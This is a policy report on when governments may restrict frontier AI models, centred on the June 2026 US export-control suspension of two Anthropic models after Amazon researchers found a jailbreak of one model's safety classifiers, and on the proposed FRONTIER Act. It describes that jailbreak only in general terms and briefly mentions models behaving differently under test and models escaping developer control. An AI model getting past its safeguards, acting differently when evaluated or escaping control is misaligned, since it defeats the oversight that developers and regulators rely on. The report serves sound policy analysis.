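# How to decide when a frontier AI model may be restricted: proposed rules, reviewers and courts

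## What it means to restrict a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer, the company that trains it, may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the work. The model can write software, answer medical questions or look for weaknesses in a computer network. A restriction is any government measure that delays, limits, suspends or ends the training of such a model, its release to the public, or its use inside the company that made it. Supporters of such measures fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack vital computer systems. Sceptics point out that very many people rely on these models, and that a government able to switch them off may do so on poor evidence. The debate was hypothetical until June 2026, when the US government used an export-control order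 to take two models made by the company Anthropic out of service.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" over "do" because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities, and many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows. As a first filter, they suggested the amount of computation used in training, with 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion) as a plausible threshold. They also acknowledged that their definition was too loose for a statute. Lawmakers have mostly used training computation anyway, because it can be counted.

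### Hosted models and published weights

Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. These hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, arranges the ways of sharing a model on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use it. Next are models that people can use only through an app, followed by models that other companies' software can call over the internet. Customers may fine-tune some of the latter, which means adjusting them with extra training. The weights stay with the developer in all these cases. Further along, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, making the model "open-weight". At the far end, it publishes the training data and code as well.

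Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore record, filter or refuse a request, close the user's account, or fix a fault for all users at once. It can also stop answering requests altogether, as Anthropic did for all customers of the two models in June 2026.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says published weights come with "no undo button". Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies on private disks or other sites. The developer cannot see who is running the model or make anyone install a corrected version. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* mentions the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

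Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models. The paper notes that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. It concludes that lower test results should trigger precautions for open-weight models than for closed ones. This conclusion carries some weight because Z.AI has an interest in open release.

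If a government wrongly allows a hosted model, it can later order the model off the servers, and if it wrongly suspends one, it can lift the suspension. But if it wrongly allows a model's weights to be published, a later order can't remove all the copies others have made. A restriction meant to keep an open-weight model's abilities out of circulation therefore has to come before release, before anyone has seen how the public will use the model.

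Open weights still have benefits. Outside researchers can examine the models closely, a hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company, and speakers of small languages can adapt one that no large developer would adapt for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest frontier models takes serious hardware and skill, so the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

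A developer can also lose the power to withdraw a closed model if its weights are leaked or stolen. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of a model called LLaMa, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

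### Training, release and use after release

A government can restrict a model while a developer is training it, when the developer wants to release it, or once people are using it.

Anderljung and colleagues gave two reasons for intervening during training, before the public can use a model. Thieves can steal the weights before release, and developers use models internally well before they sell them, which blurs the line between building a model and using it. An authority might therefore ask for proof of good security, or for a risk assessment before a training run begins. Such early controls have precedents, though they are less common than approval at the point of sale. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even for test flights, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. In Britain, the House of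 Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on training and internal use as a separate gap from the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of a power to halt deployment.

Release is the more familiar checkpoint. Drug manufacturers, for example, must show test results before they can sell a medicine. Besides approving or blocking a model's release, an authority can allow it on condition that the developer adds protections or limits who gets access.

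Approval at release cannot permanently settle whether a model should be restricted. Customers fine-tune models, connect them to new tools and find better ways to prompt them, and each of these can increase what a model can do without any change by the developer. A later restriction can respond to evidence that did not exist at release, but it also affects people who have since built their work around the model. If the weights are public, the restriction can apply to download sites and some users, but it can hardly control the model itself.

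Developers already draw similar lines for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that specialises in testing AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's policy, more dangerous models need safeguards earlier. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. These commitments are all voluntary, and the companies can revise them.

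### Safeguards, jailbreaks and capability evaluations

Safeguards are measures that keep people from using a model to cause harm. Developers filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, limit who may use the riskiest functions, and train the model to refuse certain requests. They combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. Someone who has the model's weights can remove the filters and train the model to stop refusing.

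A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* separates narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company suspects that no developer can currently block every jailbreak. It had an interest in saying so, since it had just lost two products over a jailbreak, but independent evidence also suggests this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and finds that the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. The existence of a jailbreak therefore does little to distinguish a dangerous model from any other, and a decision to restrict one has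 to consider what the jailbreak unlocks and how much effort it takes.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. The testers try to draw out the model's full ability. A strong result is more informative than a weak one, because a weak result may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers missed the right approach. Anderljung and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model exhaustively, and noted that models sometimes behave differently under test than in use. Capability evaluations also don't measure how well a model's safeguards work, and a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a moderately capable one with none.

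### Three tests for a restriction

A power to restrict models can fail because it is secret, because it is more restrictive than the danger justifies, or because the people using it misunderstand the model. Each failure has a corresponding test.

A restriction is *transparent* if those affected and the public can know the rules, the reasons and the evidence. The current US arrangements do badly by this standard. The Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models by October 2026, and Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covers. Transparency has limits, because publishing a working jailbreak as evidence would give it to everyone. Some evidence may have to go only to a judge or an independent reviewer.

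A restriction is *proportionate* if it goes no further than the danger requires. Judging this means comparing the possible restrictions as well as assessing the danger. If blocking one function or one group of users would be enough, a full shutdown is too much. A developer can apply these narrower restrictions to a model it hosts, but has very little ability to do so once the weights are published.

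A restriction is *technically informed* if the findings behind it rest on competent examination of the model. It matters who examined the model, which version they had, whether the safeguards were on, and whether anyone else could repeat the result.

These tests bind the government as much as the developer. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) objects that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A restricted company would want such a process, and so would anyone who wants a restriction to survive a challenge.

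### History: from licensing to disclosure

The most careful early treatment of requiring government permission for frontier models was a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed starting with safety standards, written by experts from several sectors, and with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. To make developers comply, a supervisory authority could fine them, or the state could require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps another to develop one. A developer would get its licence by showing that it met the standards.

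They hedged the licensing idea heavily, saying it suited only the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and could be excessive for the models of 2023. They warned that early rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that regulators without enough expertise might fall under the industry's influence, and that compliance costs might entrench the largest companies. But licensing was not a fringe position that year. OpenAI openly argued for it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

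California came closest to a binding regime with Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in 2024. The bill put duties on developers of large models and on the firms that supply their computing power. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and the legislature, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off models under their direct control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This limit matters because no developer could turn off copies of a model that others had already downloaded. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill.

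Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill selected models by their cost and computing power. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. The 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues partly answers this second objection. Rules tied to the setting work for hospitals and banks, which a regulator can find, but the people most likely to misuse a general-purpose model are criminals and hostile states, who will not seek a regulator's permission. Newsom and the paper were closer on small specialised models, which the paper left to other, more targeted laws. Newsom did not reject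 restriction altogether. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but asked for rules better grounded in evidence.

Later rules were milder. California, New York and Illinois passed laws that mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The newer state bills dropped the shutdown duty, and CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. At the federal level, the executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. That same month, the government used export controls to act against two particular models.

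### What a framework has to settle

Any law that is to replace such improvisation needs an answer to each of the following questions.

1. Whom does it cover? A computing threshold is easy to check but can miss a small, dangerous model. A capability threshold sits closer to the danger, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies.
2. What must someone show, and how firmly? It makes a great difference whether the developer has to prove that the model is safe enough or the government has to prove that it is dangerous.
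3. Who examines the model? The developer knows it best and has the most to lose from a bad result.
4. Who decides? The examiners may be the wrong people to weigh a danger against the cost of losing the model, and politicians may be the wrong people to read a test.
5. Which measures are available, at which stage, and for how long?
6. Which appeal does the developer have, and does the restriction stay in force while a court considers it?

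## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two versions, and three days later nobody could use either. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them, so the company gave it only to selected organisations that wanted to defend their own systems, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the version for the general public, was the same model with heavier safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each conversation, and when a request looked like hacking they blocked it and passed it to an older, weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones.

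### From release to shutdown

Anthropic told government officials about the release several times beforehand and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company also says that US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute were among those who spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

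Relations between Anthropic and government officials were already poor. Anthropic had been widening access to an earlier Mythos model since April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the company added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved. One was a telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic cut off the firm's access when asked. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

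Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, prompted the suspension. Its researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to the company. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy had mentioned it to officials during a call about something else, and also told Bessent that he worried about every company's frontier models. Sources for *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report by Cai and Haslett (2026), say instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

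Accounts of the next day also differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the warning came in a 1 p.m. call, when the caller gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued the company's case in a series of calls with senior officials, and the models stayed online.

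At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to have a licence "until further notice" to export or transfer either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The order did not bar American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality and risked civil and criminal penalties if it broke the order, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

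When Amodei called Lutnick that night and pointed out that the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. The official told Axios that the company's early changes did not satisfy the NSA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models.

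On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. A second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier in the month, while Anthropic described the approved users as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could choose its users.

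Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

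He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if the company failed to keep its commitments. The terms did not specify how safe a model had to be, and they also covered models Anthropic had not yet built.

The technical remedy was a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops more innocent requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though CAISI's view is known only from Anthropic's account, not from a published finding. The reported praise for the old safeguards is surprising, because the government had kept the product off the market over them.

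### What the order could lawfully cover

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for an export. The bureau normally controls an export by publishing a rule that names the item. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters are quick partly because few people have to agree to them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that this one had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

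The letter cites two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but says Commerce had never before used such grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. A Canadian hospital, for example, would have needed a licence because of a provision about military-intelligence users.

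It is harder to say what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on dangerous material it produces, and on any use of it.

Export law fits the models' weights best because they are the technology itself. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the fault, without affecting foreign customers.

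A more promising argument is that the models' dangerous outputs are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. An answer that helps someone build an attack might then count as an export. But this argument would support controlling particular answers, while Lutnick's letter names the models themselves and does not identify the controlled items they would help make. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers.

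The remaining possibility is that the order restricts remote use itself, which is how Mayer Brown reads it. That conflicts with opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, in which Commerce told companies that using software on a distant server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power. This is only weak evidence, since legislatures also pass laws to settle doubts.

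Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers Commerce a possible reply. A rival laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation, which Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies use. Access might then amount to handing over the technology slowly. The essay finds this argument weak because the regulations don't treat ordinary software that way. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export.

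Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". Other lawyers were more sympathetic. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Loveless (2026) argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. This is a good answer to the claim that a model can never be subject to export law, but it does not establish that answering a customer's question exports the model. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

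### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks argued that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and believed it had "proof".

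Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its statement of 12 June. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration, and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. These showed Fable 5 finding a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

In its fuller account of 30 June, Anthropic said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But all eight of the other models that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company classed the finding as within its deliberate margin of error, among tasks that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless.

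Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked for the sort of help that defenders need every day. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the report. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to lift the order, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

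Still, the two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked what the bypass had produced, and the answer was nothing new. Officials could reply that a safeguard had failed, and that the next person to get past it might obtain something worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the whole affair foolish, but in *The Once and Future Fable* he takes this reply seriously and proposes a test. Someone would use Fable 5 and the bypass to try to exploit an unrepaired flaw in real software, without knowing where the flaw is. It would have to be a flaw that Mythos can exploit and other public models can't. Anthropic's published comparison is an easier test because it covers only the flaws that Amazon had already reported.

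A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic's opening position had been to do nothing. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could describe the same phone calls, because Amodei thought officials had misunderstood the finding and tried to explain it, while they wanted the model taken down first. Mowshowitz sides with the officials on this one point. He argues that a government needs to be able to demand that a model go offline and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency, so Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 and argued afterwards.

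### Suspicions about the motive

Many observers doubted that the jailbreak was the only reason for the suspension. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using them and labelling the company a supply-chain risk, the first American firm to be given that label. (In August a judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026); the government was expected to fight the ruling.) Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, objected to the selective use of export controls against a disfavoured firm.

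Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because no other company's model had passed the level of danger set by Mythos. OpenAI's experience lends this some support. Later in June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own. The public evidence does not show how much of that difference came from hostility and how much from timing.

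Officials also gave reasons for the order that called for different remedies. Sacks said the government would lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official had said the day before that the model must stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group had played a part. Anthropic says nobody raised the suspected access with it in the talks about the jailbreak. A better classifier would address the jailbreak, but not the weaknesses in the government's systems or the suspected Chinese access.

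### The order against the three tests

The order fails the test of transparency. The public knows its wording because Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Lutnick gave no facts in it to support his finding of risk. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent him twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. Other developers needed those answers too, since any of them might receive a similar order. At the July hearing Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review scheme in the June executive order.

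The arguments about proportionality are less one-sided. Officials asked for a voluntary fix or withdrawal before they compelled anything, and if they were right about the danger, even a few days' delay could have been harmful. But the order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported fault was in the safeguards that distinguish Fable 5 from it. Security teams that were using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses, including teams in allied countries, lost it overnight. The annex of 26 June shows that Commerce could have taken a narrower measure by exempting vetted users from the start. Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order's terms barred a British security researcher from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish American users from foreign ones.

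On technical competence, the claim that the government acted only on a phone call goes too far. Kessler denied it under questioning and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. According to a White House official, the NSA looked at Amazon's findings before the letter went out. CAISI tested the safeguards afterwards. But the NSA's review took about a day at most, and the government has not published the results of either check. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the order was not "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", the standard it wants the law to set. The letter was plainly neither transparent nor clear, but nobody outside the government and the companies involved can check whether the technical facts supported the order.

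## Which developers are covered and what they must disclose

Lutnick's letter named the two models it applied to. A general law has to describe in advance which companies it covers, and officials can't enforce it well unless those companies disclose what their models can do. A bill in Congress and a proposal by Anthropic address both problems in detail.

### The bill and the company's proposal

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) began as part of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft and released it in early June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll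 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Over the next seven weeks, the two sponsors reworked the parts that concern the Commerce Department and narrowed the override, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases. They introduced the result as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with two more members from each party, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

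Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who doubted the legal basis of the Anthropic order, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in its sponsors' press release, though he still saw flaws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the override of state safeguards and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report a safety incident in confidence, but this doesn't cover violations that cause no incident.

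In August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in a House with a Democratic majority. The July text is still the latest full version, and its numbers may change.

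Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June 2026, the month the government suspended its models. The document has no legal force. It recommends that governments, mainly the US federal government, impose duties on developers and invest in defences against biological and cyber attack. Anthropic would have to obey these rules too, but it already publishes much of what they would require, so complying would be less of a burden for it than for a more secretive rival.

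### Where the two texts draw the line

The FRONTIER Act starts with training computation. A "frontier developer" is any organisation that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The bill then sorts these developers by size, adding up their revenue and spending, and those of their affiliates, over the previous 36 months:

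- A *large* frontier developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A *very large* one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.
- Any other frontier developer belongs to the bottom tier, which has the fewest duties.

Anthropic proposes a single tier with a computing threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, which the European Union also uses. A developer above this threshold is covered if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

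Under Anthropic's proposal, a company that earns $800 million a year from AI and whose biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would have to publish its safety plans and hire an outside evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would impose no requirements on that company, regardless of its revenue, because none of its models has reached 10^26 operations.

A company can also fall within the FRONTIER Act's large tier but outside Anthropic's rules. A younger company might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations while taking in $30 million in revenue and spending $400 million a year. Over three years, its revenue would total $90 million and its spending $1.2 billion, enough for the Act's large tier. But it would miss both of Anthropic's financial tests, so Anthropic's rules would not apply to it.

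The bill's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit. Anthropic's proposal requires only one or the other, so it would cover that laboratory based on spending alone. The bill's gap is a weakness because a laboratory with no product may still be using a very capable model internally for its own research.

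### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, so its definition determines what developers have to look for. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

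- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so it would exclude $2 billion of damage by a model that stole $2 million in each of a thousand unconnected frauds. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, presumably including most military use.

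The definition doesn't make clear whether help counts as publicly available if people can get it from another AI model. This was central to the dispute over Fable 5, where Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could write the same attack code. That defence might help a developer under the weapons clause, which covers only help that is not publicly available. The bill separately excludes information that people can already find, but only if they can find it somewhere "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. This restriction is sensible, because otherwise developers could use each dangerous model to justify the next. But a developer's lawyers would surely point out that the weapons clause has no such wording.

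Anthropic recommends California's definition of catastrophic risk, which uses similar figures, and asks developers to focus on four dangers. Three of them, biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, overlap with the bill's list. The fourth is automated research and development, which could speed up the other three. The bill does not list it, perhaps because it is a cause of harm more than a kind of harm. Anthropic's list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the bill includes.

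### If dangerous models become cheaper to train

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms and hardware into account. This limit on the official's power is odd, because better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold.

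Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A dangerous model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in a year, which is exactly the federal threshold, and the law covers only models above it. The first company to build such a model would have to report on it, but a company that built an equally capable one two years later, using 5 × 10^25 operations, would not. Anthropic's lower threshold would delay the problem by a little over three years. The real rate may be slower or faster, and distillation from a rival's model could reduce the computation some followers need even further.

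Two arguments support the one-way rule. Computing gets cheaper and inflation pushes up revenue, so fixed thresholds gradually cover ordinary companies, and raising the thresholds releases those companies. A regulator that can't lower the thresholds also can't extend its own reach without asking Congress. But Congress took no final action on this bill in the months after the June suspension, and it may be slow to act on the next problem too. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria every year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overbroad discretion, and its wording doesn't limit the review to changes in one direction.

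Section 9 of the bill makes the gap more serious because it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning frontier-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. A state that tried to cover a dangerous model below the federal threshold might therefore lose in court, although it could argue that such a model isn't "frontier AI". The revision announced in November would reduce that risk by letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

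The bill would also let federal officials issue emergency orders, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes as the only way they could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under the bill, so officials could not use an emergency order against it. The emergency-order provision would not stop them from sending its developer another export-control letter, however. Companies below the threshold would avoid the paperwork, but they would also lack the hearing and time limits that come with an emergency order.

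### Companies, models or capabilities

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers should choose which companies to cover instead of which models. They suggest a test such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. One of their reasons is that training computation is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability, because developers now get large improvements from training methods applied after the main run and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Another is that much of the danger comes from a company's conduct, such as poor security or careless internal use, whichever model it is selling. A spending test would also exempt universities and small start-ups, and accountants already know how to measure spending.

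This approach suits duties that apply to a whole organisation, such as security and whistleblower protection. It works less well for deciding whether to restrict a particular model, since a rich company makes many harmless ones. It would also miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply or by starting from someone else's published model. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework both compromise by using computation to identify the developers covered and money to decide which of them have heavier duties.

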